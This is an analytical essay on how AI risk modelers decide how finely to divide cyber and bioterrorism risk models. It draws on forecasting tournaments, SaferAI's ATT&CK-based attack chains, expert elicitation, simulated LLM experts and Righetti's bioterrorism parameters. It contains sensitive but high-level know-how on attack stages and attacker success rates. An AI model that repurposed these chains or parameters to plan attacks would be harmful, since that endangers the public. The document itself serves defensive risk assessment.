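| Completed all three | 6.6% | 5.2% |

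Someone who multiplied the three rates would have concluded that AI helped, and would have underestimated the success rates several-fold. The true rates were higher because the same people tended to succeed at all three tasks, like the skilled gangs in the earlier example. A forecaster who predicts the final outcome directly doesn't need to estimate how strongly success at one task is linked to success at the others.

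But we can learn little about AI from nine successes in total, since one or two lucky participants could have reversed the comparison. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong, which slowed people down in the assembly task. A developer deciding what to test next would learn much more from the steps than from the 5.2 percent figure.

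### Results from the 2022 tournament

One trial can't show whether generalists usually do better on technical questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a larger test, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, while a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

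The average hides differences between subjects. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the results AI systems achieved, while domain experts gave 24.6 percent. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. The experts were further off on climate technology. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

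A modeler could give most short-run questions to either generalists or specialists, but should not rely on generalists alone for a node about how capable AI will be. Generalists may be the safer choice for forecasting the adoption of a technology that its specialists are enthusiastic about. These differences come from a handful of questions, and both groups underestimated AI in the virology survey.

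Taking the median of many participants' forecasts on the same question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where such rules work well. Before paying for a panel, a modeler with a broad question can calculate both rules' forecasts for comparison.

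The tournament's results don't show whose forecasts of catastrophe to trust. The institute found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and views on long-run risks to humanity. Williams found in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biorisk experts did, except for natural pathogens, for which the medians were 1 percent and 0.85 percent.

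Generalist estimates have also become much cheaper. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters in a Metaculus contest that summer, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. In September the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. The models' median probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 percent of humanity by 2050 was 6 percent, and individual models ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. A few months earlier, the institute's panel of human experts had given 2 percent on a similar question.

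A modeler can therefore get a broad estimate in minutes, but uplift questions are conditional. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, which already equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions.

### Combining specialists and generalists

A modeler who has both kinds of people can divide the work between them without dividing the pathway.

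Specialists can supply the evidence while generalists make the estimate. For the ransomware model, incident responders would write down how many break-ins they handled and how each ended, penetration testers would summarize their results, and recovery engineers would describe which backups failed. The generalists would read all of this and then estimate the share of attempts that end with locked files. The specialists should leave out their own estimates of that share at first, since the generalists might copy them. This arrangement suits cases where the important knowledge can be written down, but works badly where specialists rely on hands-on experience.

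Parry and colleagues saw something similar when they surveyed 65 of their respondents again after the trial. Learning the results and each other's forecasts brought the respondents' estimates of outbreak risk much closer together, although most changed their estimates little or not at all. Thirty kept their estimate, 26 lowered it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Respondents received the results and the forecasts together, so it's unclear which produced the agreement, and a narrower range isn't necessarily more accurate.

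Some estimates require specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used AI risk specialists because rating the severity of 24 technical kinds of risk takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. The researchers did this knowing that domain experts often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

In such cases generalists can instead question the specialists' reasons, for example in the discussion round of the IDEA protocol. They don't need to know the field to ask how many cases an estimate rests on, or whether those cases resemble the one in the question. Someone who had asked the virologists how many beginners they had seen work without a teacher might have lowered the 30 percent. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes an incentive that a modeler could copy. The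 organizers rewarded participants both for accurate predictions and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gives specialists a reason to explain what outsiders are missing.

The remaining arrangement is a check in which specialists answer the narrow nodes, and then both they and a group of generalists answer the broad question. Suppose the specialists' answers to the nodes multiply to 5 percent, but both groups answer 8 percent to the broad question. The missing 3 points might come from a route that the model omits, or from a node that someone answered without taking account of the earlier steps. If only the generalists say 8 percent, they may not know how good the defenses are. The check is weaker if both groups have read the same report. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is one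 example of a risk model with an accompanying forecasting survey.

Jackson and colleagues favor keeping several models at different levels of detail for a related reason. Two models may give different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of three possible defenses, and a decision may require only the ranking. If the rankings differ, the assumption that causes the difference is worth investigating.

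### Disagreement hidden in a single number

Forecasters can give the same answer to a broad question while having incompatible ideas of what would happen. For example, two forecasters might each put the annual risk of a biological attack at 1 percent. The first pictures 100 groups of amateurs a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The second pictures one skilled group with a 1 in 100 chance. If an AI system makes amateurs ten times more likely to succeed and does nothing for skilled groups, the first forecaster's estimate should rise to about 10 percent, and the second's should stay at 1 percent. A modeler who has only the two original numbers couldn't tell that the estimates should now differ.

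The outbreak forecasts show signs of this. Respondents disagreed widely about how many novices could complete laboratory work, yet those who predicted the trial best gave only a slightly lower outbreak risk than everyone else (a median of 0.18 percent against 0.3). The 0.3 percent was the middle of a range in which a quarter of respondents said 0.005 percent or less and a quarter said 1 percent or more, a factor of 200. Spreads of that size were common in the almanac questions where dividing the problem helped. The outcome's definition adds to the difficulty, because "human-caused" covered both deliberate releases and laboratory accidents, which call for different precautions.

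A modeler can divide the pathway into steps to explain an estimate without asking anyone to estimate each step. Forecasters can use a diagram of the steps to show where their reasons apply, and the modeler can ask which step their estimate depends on most. Jackson and colleagues note that building a model is useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it reveals assumptions, gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks.

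Answers to a broad question under several conditions can reveal even more. Parry and colleagues asked for the outbreak risk if a repeat of the trial with newer AI models produced various results. The median was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of novices completed the core tasks, 0.7 percent if 25 percent of those with AI did, and 1.3 percent if half did. A straight line almost fits these answers:

risk in percent = 0.2 + 0.02 × (percentage of novices who succeed)

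It gives 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2. The 0.2 would be the risk that doesn't depend on novices' skill, such as laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and the rest would be the risk from novices. On this reading, novices account for a third of the risk today and five-sevenths of the risk once a quarter of them can do the work. The forecasters never estimated how many novices would try, how many would get materials or what would happen after a release.

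The division rests on only three medians from people who disagreed widely, so it is a hypothesis. The modeler could check it by asking the respondents directly what share of the risk they attribute to novices, which takes one question instead of a whole chain of them. A modeler choosing between two defenses that act on the same stage, such as two ways of screening DNA orders, would still have to ask about that stage separately, because changing the number of successful novices doesn't distinguish between the two defenses.

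## How AI cyber risk modelers set the granularity

SaferAI began with a coarse model of a cyberattack and then made it finer. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), modeled an attack in which a gang sends carefully targeted emails to employees of a large American company, installs malware and steals data or money. The model had six parts: the number of gangs, the attempts each one makes, three success probabilities and the damage per attack. To keep the model simple enough to estimate, the researchers used the third probability to cover four ATT&CK tactics, from spreading through the network to copying the data out.

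The researchers asked experts about only one of the six parts, the probability that the gang's malware works. Of the 20 people they invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers dropped two of those for misreading what they were asked. They don't describe the misreading, but a broad step leaves room for one. They had defined the step as developing and deploying malware, while the question mentioned only creating it. Starting from a baseline of 25 percent, the experts put the probability at 30 to 35 percent with the AI models of the time, and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest tasks they were shown.

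Later in 2025 the team published a general method and nine cyber models built with it. These have up to 14 attack steps.

### Which terms to split, and when to stop

Murray and colleagues weigh the clarity of narrow questions against the danger of missing real attack routes, and they choose a different level of detail for each term of the risk equation. They split the attempts per year only once, into actors and attempts per actor, which adds little complexity. They divide the probability of success much more finely. They consider it the most complex and informative term, and its steps show where a defense or a new benchmark would help most. This would be useful to the people who use the model even if one person knew the answer to every step.

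Five rules govern the splitting. The examples in the right-hand column are invented:

| Rule | What can go wrong otherwise |
| --- | --- |
| Keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step, and until the steps capture all the ways AI could help | One node for "the attack succeeds" mixes writing emails with cracking passwords, and AI may help much more with one than the other |
| Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path | A gang that fails to obtain administrator rights steals what it can reach and leaves, so the remaining steps no longer describe it |
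| Avoid steps that merely help | If 60 percent of gangs delete their traces, a required step for it cuts the result by 40 percent, although many gangs succeed without doing so |
| Avoid steps that fail for the same reason as an earlier one | If antivirus software is already part of a 50 percent estimate for running the malware, a separate 60 percent for evading it wrongly lowers the result to 30 percent |
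| Don't split where choosing the parts adds more error than it removes | Records show that a quarter of attempts get in but not how, and the modeler has to guess the routes |

The first rule increases the number of steps, and the other four limit it. Murray and colleagues say the last rule typically applies where there are data on a step's outcome but not on the mechanisms behind it.

Only the first rule mentions expertise, and it does so loosely. The modelers judge whether "an expert" could estimate a step, and they recruit experts who know both cybersecurity and AI, rather than a malware analyst for one step and a penetration tester for the next. The rule therefore limits how hard each question is but doesn't match questions to different communities of experts.

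To save questions, the team also doesn't ask how much AI would raise a probability that is already above 85 percent without it. AI could multiply such a probability by at most 1.18 (1 ÷ 0.85), so leaving out the increase for one step changes little, but the omission matters more in a long chain. If four steps each have an 85 percent chance of success without AI, and AI raises them all to 100 percent, the attack's success rate nearly doubles, and the model leaves out that increase.

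### Why the models use ATT&CK tactics

For the nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues considered attack trees, which lay out the steps an attacker could take to reach a goal. One option was to draw a tree for a typical network and use it for all similar targets. They rejected this for three reasons. First, one network can't represent how AI's effect on attacks might vary across networks. Second, there is little data on any specific network setup. Third, a full tree might need more expert answers than anyone could collect, and estimating the links between so many numbers risks overfitting, in which a model reproduces the quirks of scarce data. Only the third reason has much to do with limited resources, so a team with more resources would still have had reason to keep its models more abstract.

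The modelers chose ATT&CK over the Cyber Kill Chain, a shorter list of attack phases from the defense company Lockheed Martin, because ATT&CK's 14 tactics can describe both a hobbyist's short attack and a state's long one. Attackers don't use the tactics in a fixed order, and they may repeat some and skip others. The modelers therefore kept a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack, and they asked for one probability covering all the attacker's uses of it.

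This caps the number of steps at 14 but makes some of the questions harder. Suppose a gang has to move from machine to machine three times. Its probability of success is 0.7 the first time, then 0.9 and 0.95 because it can reuse what worked. The expert has to estimate the overall probability, about 0.60, without writing down the three separate ones. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may lower the quality of the answers, and they suggest dividing such steps further in future work.

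In some models, the modelers set the probability of success for certain tactics at 100 percent. Reconnaissance (research on the target) and resource development (preparing tools and infrastructure) come before an attempt, so a gang that fails at them makes fewer attempts. Defense evasion overlaps with most other tactics, so counting it separately would count the same failures twice. As a result, the experts have to account for AI's help with these tactics in other steps. If an AI system picks better targets, for example, they should raise the probability of getting in. A company that reads the results step by step would then think AI had improved the break-in, when it had actually improved the research.

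ATT&CK also lists techniques under each tactic, which are specific methods such as stealing stored passwords. The modelers split a tactic into techniques under four rules:

1. They split it if tests of AI systems would measure the techniques in meaningfully different ways.
2. They added only techniques that are essential to the scenario.
3. They kept it whole if nobody can say with much confidence how the attacker would proceed.
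4. They kept it whole if it nearly always succeeds.

The first of these rules is meant to serve benchmarks, and the second and fourth keep the model small. Only the third depends on what people know, and it shaped the models of the strongest attackers. Three of the nine models cover attackers at the top two levels of RAND's scale, two on sabotage of infrastructure and one on espionage by a state. In those three, the modelers did not divide steps such as initial access into techniques, because the methods are often unknown or vary a great deal and a list would be speculation.

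Some gangs break in only to sell the access, and most of the harm comes later, when a buyer uses it for something like ransomware. In one model, Murray and colleagues covered the seller's work in depth and estimated the buyer's part roughly. They suggest that modelers could link two models at the sale. Little would need to pass between the two models, since the seller mainly hands over stolen passwords, although buyers use those passwords for several different purposes.

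### Two benchmarks for all the steps

Modelers justify the detail largely by their wish to attach a benchmark to each step. Murray and colleagues split steps that would otherwise need several benchmarks at once. They reviewed about two dozen cyber benchmarks and kept two, often rejecting the others because the tests used multiple-choice questions or another AI model as the judge. Cybench consists of 40 security puzzles of the kind that hackers solve in competitions, and BountyBench consists of 40 real software flaws from programs in which companies pay people to report them.

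All the uplift estimates in the nine models depend on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. The team used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting software. Neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people, yet the first of the nine models concerns phishing. The team used the same five tasks from a benchmark for every factor assigned to it, so a model with ten factors rests on the same ten tasks as a model with two. The extra factors add more judgments about those tasks, but no more test results. The argument from benchmarks would be much stronger if each factor had its own test.

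### One panel for every node

Murray and colleagues had human experts estimate the factors in one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks against small companies. They approached 43 people with experience in cybersecurity or in similar studies, and nine took part. The model had ten factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert was asked for 50 estimates per round, or 100 over two rounds, each with a range and written reasons. At the pace that Hemming and colleagues advise for face-to-face work, 100 estimates would take five to seven full days. The experts worked on their own time, with an online discussion between rounds.

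The same nine people answered every question because, according to the team, estimating one quantity in a model helps with the others. For example, someone who has just thought about how a gang gets its software past antivirus has a clearer picture of the gang when considering how it then seeks administrator rights.

The simulation also depends on the same experts estimating every step. In each run, it picks one expert and uses only that person's answers for the whole chain. Suppose one expert gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 0.72 and 0.06, which average 0.39. Averaging each step first would give 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which matches neither expert's view of the attack. With a separate panel for each step, no expert's answers would cover the whole chain.

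Five specialist panels of nine, each covering two factors, would have produced the same 900 estimates as the single panel of nine, with 20 per person instead of 100. But the team would have needed 45 experts instead of nine, and at the same acceptance rate it would have had to invite 215 people. The true number might be lower, because specialists who didn't also have to understand AI would be easier to find. The scarcity of experts was therefore a strong practical reason to use one panel, whatever the benefits of consistency. The resulting model is unusual in that it is finely divided, yet one group of experts answers questions about every part. The experts get easier questions, but some fall outside their specialty.

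### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds half the time, its success rate can at most double, but an expert can predict ten times as many gangs.

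That limit affects the final number as well as the experts' answers, and it suggests that the team put the detail in the wrong place. It divided the probability of success finely but barely divided the terms with the widest disagreement. A separate analysis across all nine models found that the four main factors (actors, attempts, success and damage) contributed about equally to the uncertainty in total risk, yet three of them got little or no division. The experiments on almanac questions point the same way, since splitting helped most with large numbers that people knew little about. But splitting the number of gangs would help only if someone knows the parts, and gangs don't publish staffing figures.

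The study also tested whether the experts knew which of their answers were weak. If they did, their ranges should usually be wider where their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation doesn't prove that an expert was overconfident, because the group could be wrong. But some experts' ranges would be little help to a modeler who wanted to give each expert more weight on the steps they know best.

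Long questionnaires may also tire experts into making mistakes. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline for attacks without it, and another gave identical estimates at all five capability levels. Both may have had reasons for these answers, but fatigue could also explain them.

### Simulated experts for the other eight models

Repeating this process for all nine models would have taken one panel up to nine months of part-time work. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave it five written personas with different backgrounds in cybersecurity. One persona, for example, leads a team that companies hire to attack their systems. The personas gave their estimates in a single round, because a second round had not improved them. One human expert then checked all the estimates for implausible values.

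Cost clearly drove this choice. The choice also shows that assigning roles is not the same as consulting specialists, because the five personas draw on the same training. Their answers varied less than those of the nine people, and a persona labeled a malware specialist has no evidence that the others lack.

The team also ran the simulated experts on the small-company ransomware model to compare them with the humans. The two groups' probability estimates were within 6 percent of each other on average and never more than 15 percent apart, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors. If three quantities were each 70 percent lower, their product would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or less than 3 percent of the human figure. The humans' estimates of how much AI raises total risk were sometimes more than ten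 times the simulated experts', and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. The totals differed this much even though the two groups nearly agreed on the probabilities, the finely divided part of the model.

In two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI systems of October 2025 would reduce the expected harm. This is partly because they expected those systems to mislead attackers and slow them down, and partly because of how the team averages ranges. The team calculates an average as (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose the baseline for the number of gangs runs from 1 to 50, with a most likely value of 5. The average is (1 + 20 + 50) ÷ 6, or about 12. A simulated expert who thinks AI will attract slightly more gangs might answer 6, with a narrow range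 of 4 to 8. The average is then (4 + 24 + 8) ÷ 6 = 6, so a predicted increase becomes a fall of about half, and a model with more steps has more places where this can happen.

It also weakens the ranking of steps, which was the main purpose of dividing the model finely. Across the nine models, AI seems to help attackers most with running malicious software, with the final damaging action and with getting in. But the pattern varies, and in some models getting in has a negative score, possibly because of narrow ranges like those in the example. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

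### What one reviewer caught

Before anyone estimated uplift, a cybersecurity expert reviewed each model's baseline numbers. The test in which the team falsified three of twelve probabilities was a check on this review. The false values and the reviewer's reactions were:

| Step | Original best guess | False value | Reviewer's reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running the software | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
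| Obtaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting the data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

All three reactions lean toward the original. They also show an advantage of fine division. Two of the false values were too high and one was too low, so the errors partly cancelled and the product fell only from about 0.32 to 0.19. A reviewer who saw only the product would have had much less to object to than one who saw 25 percent for a step that rarely stops anyone.

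But the test is weak evidence for the quality of the review. The team had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, so he probably read it more suspiciously than usual. The published comments cover only the three false steps, so readers can't tell how many of the nine genuine numbers he also disputed. If he had objected to three of the twelve steps at random, he would have picked exactly the false ones about 0.5 percent of the time. Six random objections would have included all three false steps about 9 percent of the time, and nine would have included them 38 percent of the time.

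The false numbers may also have influenced him. He was shown 85 percent instead of the original 50, and he proposed 60. Murray and colleagues raise this concern about all their reviews, since a person who starts from a finished model may drift toward its numbers. They suggest asking several experts to build models separately and then reconcile them. This would cost more, but it would also show whether the experts divide the attack into the same steps, which a review of finished steps can't do.

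### A network without an attack chain

Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network built from a risk threshold, a level of risk at which a developer or regulator should act. The network has no gang, victim or sequence of steps. Their sample threshold is the point at which AI changes attackers' methods so much that defenders can't keep up, or rapidly changes the threat landscape. They break this threshold into variables until the variables describe every part of it.

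For phishing, the variables include how realistic AI-written messages are, how well attackers can tailor them to a victim, how much of the work is automated and how much the volume of attacks has grown. Each variable has a few possible states. The variable for growth in volume has four, and their probabilities might depend on other variables, such as the availability of AI tools and the quality of phishing filters.

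This stopping rule depends on the wording of the threshold, and modelers consider afterward whether an expert could estimate each node. Even so, the variables can be separated by type of evidence more easily than attack steps can. Test results help estimate how realistic the messages are, prices on criminal marketplaces help estimate automation, and studies of employees help estimate who falls for a message. A modeler could consult a different group of experts about each variable. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54 percent of people clicked on links in messages from a fully automated system, about the same as for messages by human experts, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. An expert could use that result to estimate one node without having to assess the whole attack.

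Other nodes are harder to estimate. An industry group counted 274,681 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. The increase began before capable language models were widely available and has many causes, so modelers have to judge how much of it is due to AI.

Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's judgment as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. If an expert says that 30 percent of messages get past a filter, and the modeler gives that judgment the weight of 20 cases, it counts as 6 successes in 20. If a later test finds that 40 of 100 messages get through, the combined estimate is 46 out of 120, or 38 percent. A node's estimate can therefore start as a judgment and rely more on measurement as data arrive, without any change to the model's structure.

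Unlike SaferAI's chains, the network can also include defenses as nodes, which the nine models mostly leave out, and can be used to infer the likely causes of an outcome. SaferAI's models record only the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. That is enough to calculate the chance of a complete attack but not, for example, what a failure at one step implies about another. However, such a network needs a large number of conditional answers, which Jackson and colleagues have not yet collected. Their phishing example names variables and sources of evidence but is not a working model with numbers. They expect the first networks to be small or medium-sized and limited to narrow questions, partly because there may not be enough data for a complex one.

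### Detail only at the bottlenecks

Researchers at Google DeepMind put the detail where attackers spend the most effort. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez and colleagues start with a "basket" of representative attack chains, then look for bottlenecks, the phases that are hard for the attacker and so give the defender the best chance to disrupt the attack. They identified bottlenecks by asking experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in historical cases. Murray and colleagues report that a phase counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of the attack's total resources, and that Rodriguez's team then measures how much AI reduces the cost of those phases.

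A hypothetical attack might have seven phases that account for 5, 35, 5, 30, 5, 5 and 15 percent of its cost. Three phases pass the 10 percent cutoff, and together they make up 80 percent of the cost. If AI halves the cost of the largest phase, the whole attack becomes 17.5 percent cheaper. Halving the cost of one of the 5 percent phases saves only 2.5 percent, so studying that phase in detail would add little. The cutoff also limits the work, because at most ten phases can each account for 10 percent or more of the cost.

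This way of deciding where to add detail takes the least work, and SaferAI follows similar logic when it declines to split steps that nearly always succeed. But cost and probability can identify different bottlenecks. Sending a thousand phishing emails costs very little and nearly all of them fail, so a model based on cost would treat the emails as a minor phase, while a model based on probability would treat them as the main obstacle. Murray and colleagues prefer probability because it has the same definition in every field, whereas cost combines time, money and knowledge, which someone has to convert into a single unit. They concede that cost may give a simpler measure of uplift. A modeler could ask experts for costs first, to find which phases deserve attention, and then for probabilities only within those phases.

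### Whether the data justify the detail

Builders of SaferAI's chains and of the Bayesian network helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which reports on the workshop of 22 experts, so the doubts it records about fine models come partly from people who build risk models themselves. The participants argued that where evidence is sparse and biased, extra nodes can make the result extremely sensitive to assumptions that nobody can support, and a simpler model may give steadier guidance even if it leaves out real mechanisms. They thought that combining many weak signals might at least yield estimates of the right order of magnitude.

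These are reasoned opinions, since the workshop did not compare a fine and a coarse model of the same attack. SaferAI's results partly support them. Much of the disagreement was about numbers that a finer chain doesn't affect, and the scores for individual steps depended on how wide a simulated expert's ranges were. But the false baseline numbers were visible only because the model had separate steps.

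The right level of detail may also depend on the model's purpose, which is one reason the participants expect the field to need several models. A regulator checking whether a risk has crossed a limit needs a clear and repeatable total, while a company choosing between defenses needs a model that includes the steps those defenses act on. Jackson and colleagues list criteria for choosing granularity with sparse data as a research priority, so modelers don't yet have an agreed rule.

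Adding detail to each model also limits how many a team can build. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and methods allow about 560 combinations, many of them implausible, and the team modeled nine. Murray and colleagues say a scenario needed a lot of detail before anyone could estimate it credibly, so they covered fewer scenarios. Workshop participants noted that the total from the selected scenarios is best read as a lower bound on the risk. A regulator setting a limit might learn more from 30 rough models than from nine detailed ones, but a rough model is useful only if someone can answer the broad questions it depends on.

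The strongest remaining argument for separate steps is that researchers can test them one at a time. Participants proposed comparing parts of a model with the results of randomized trials. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions for such trials before the results arrive. They also predict that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out noticeably more attacks that both steal and lock a victim's data. Companies that track criminals could check this prediction.

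## How modelers of biological and loss-of-control risk set the granularity

SaferAI could use ATT&CK for the steps of the attacks it modeled. Modelers of biological weapons and loss of control have no such catalog, so they have to decide for themselves how to divide their models.

### Six parameters for one kind of bioterrorism

Luca Righetti's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a single scenario. One person, or a group of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, makes a known virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti multiplies six parameters, and he estimates the first four separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering ("science graduates" below), and everyone else:

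| Parameter | Who comes closest to knowing it | Righetti's rating of the evidence | Baseline value (biology PhDs / science graduates / others) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with the education and money | Statisticians of education and income | High | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million |
| Share able to do the technical work | Virologists and people who train laboratory staff | Low | 20% / 1% / 0.1% |
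| Share who would get past the other obstacles | Police and biosecurity officials | Medium | 67% / 26% / 26% |
| Share who try in a given year | Terrorism researchers and intelligence agencies | Low | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 per million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | Virologists and epidemiologists | Low | 20% for all |
| Deaths in an epidemic | Epidemiologists and historians of pandemics | High | 2.5 million for all |

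Righetti's parameters are divided roughly as professions are, though he doesn't assign them to professions, and the kind of evidence he uses changes with almost every parameter. He uses counts of degrees and household wealth for the first parameter, compares terrorist plots and assassination attempts on US presidents for the fourth, and uses the record of natural pandemics for the last.

The second parameter, a person's chance of succeeding, depends on how hard the work is, which virologists know, and on how long the person keeps trying, a question closer to terrorism research. Righetti estimates from past plots, with diets and gym memberships as a rough check, that only 32 percent of those who try for a month would last three months, and 8 percent would last a year. Making perseverance a seventh parameter would have required 15 success rates, one for each kind of person at each of the five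 durations he considers, instead of three. He instead used perseverance only to inform his estimate of the second parameter.

The third parameter shows how easily errors could arise when separate panels estimate different parts of a model. The summary tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculation uses the same numbers as the share who get through. The wrong label does no harm while one person writes and uses the numbers. But if a separate panel of police officers had answered the question on the label, an estimate of 26 percent stopped would have meant 74 percent getting through, nearly three times the 26 percent used in the calculation.

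### Where the added risk comes from

Multiplying the baseline values for each kind of person and adding the results gives about a 0.16 percent annual chance of an epidemic. Righetti's simulation, which draws each parameter from a range, gives 0.15 percent, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 1.4 percent.

He then supposes that a trial finds AI raising the share of science graduates who can do the technical work from 1 to 11 percent, and that AI also gives satisfactory help with planning. The simulation's figure rises to 1.05 percent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Redoing the multiplication one change at a time shows how much of the increase comes from the quantity that the trial would measure:

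| Change, added to those above it | Annual chance of an epidemic |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Technical success rises from 1% to 11% for science graduates | 0.47% |
| It also rises from 20% to 40% for biology PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% for others | 0.69% |
| Science graduates and others become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The size of each step depends on the order of the steps, but in this order the measured change accounts for about a third of the increase. The rest comes from Righetti's judgment that AI would also help the other two groups and that better odds of success would lead more people to try. SaferAI's models leave out the increase in attempts.

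Dividing people by training matters because AI changes who is capable. Biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk in the baseline, but science graduates account for 60 percent of it in the AI scenario. Science graduates are much less likely than biology PhDs to try, so the risk rises only sevenfold even though the simulated number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. A model with a single average rate of trying would have predicted an elevenfold rise in risk too. Dividing people by training serves the same purpose here as dividing accounts by type did in the ransomware chain.

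### Eleven reviewers and every parameter

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model in March and April 2025. The experts included a specialist in terrorists' use of unconventional weapons, a biochemist from a homeland security consultancy, a biostatistician and a biologist who builds AI systems for research. He asked all 11 to estimate every parameter, rather than sending each question to the reviewer best placed to answer it. His instructions describe no way to skip a parameter.

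The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and gave 5th and 95th percentile values for each parameter and each kind of person. They then saw the results their answers implied and gave an "all things considered" estimate, which could differ from the product of the parameters. Finally, they saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on the exercise.

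His instructions also warned that the product of a long chain comes out too low when people ignore the earlier stages or avoid extreme probabilities. Some reviewers still had trouble. One couldn't make the third parameter conditional on the second because the two were "too intertwined". Another feared that errors would compound and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

The medians of the two groups mostly matched Righetti's ranges. The main exceptions were:

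| Parameter | Righetti | Reviewers' medians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with neither kind of degree | 100–400 million | Superforecasters: 60–250 million |
| Share of that group who get past the other obstacles | 10–70% | Experts: 5.5–40%; superforecasters also lower |
| Science graduates who try each year, per million | Up to 0.3 | Superforecasters: up to 1 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | The same for everyone | Both groups: varies with training |

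Individuals differed far more than the groups did, and for several parameters two reviewers' ranges didn't overlap. Uncertainty also grew along the chain. The median high answer was about 10 times the median low answer for the number of capable people, about 100 times for the chance of an epidemic and about 1,000 times for expected deaths.

The median reviewer put the overall annual chance of an epidemic at 0.1 percent, rising to 0.6 percent in the AI scenario. Righetti's own figures were similar, at 0.15 and 1.05 percent, but the reviewers had read his reasoning before they answered, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. They differed from him more on the number of capable people, which they expected to rise from 75,000 to 350,000, less than half the proportional increase he estimated.

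Righetti published the answers without names, so readers can't compare the terrorism specialist's estimate of who would try with the biochemist's, or tell whether specialists did better on the parameters in their own fields. He could have kept the names private and still reported each reviewer's field with their answers.

The reviewers' most useful objection may be that the chance of an epidemic depends on who carries out the attack. Suppose it is 30 percent for biology PhDs and 10 percent for everyone else. With Righetti's other values, AI then raises the annual risk from 0.20 to 0.81 percent, a fourfold increase instead of a sevenfold one, because the people it makes newly capable are the least likely to cause an epidemic. A separate panel of epidemiologists would therefore have to estimate the chance of an epidemic three times, once for each type of person.

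### Why the biological model stayed coarse

Righetti wanted readers to see and dispute each assumption, and an interactive version lets them enter their own. He also cites earlier work on terrorism risk that recommends simple models for transparency.

He also had a security reason for going into less detail about the chance of an epidemic than about the other parameters, because speculating about particular viruses could help an attacker. He offers to share more with some decision-makers. SaferAI could publish up to 14 attack steps because ATT&CK is already public. By contrast, a fine biological model would list what stops people at each point and how often, so the divisions most useful to defenders may be the ones a modeler shouldn't publish. Withholding that detail would also make it harder for outside experts to check.

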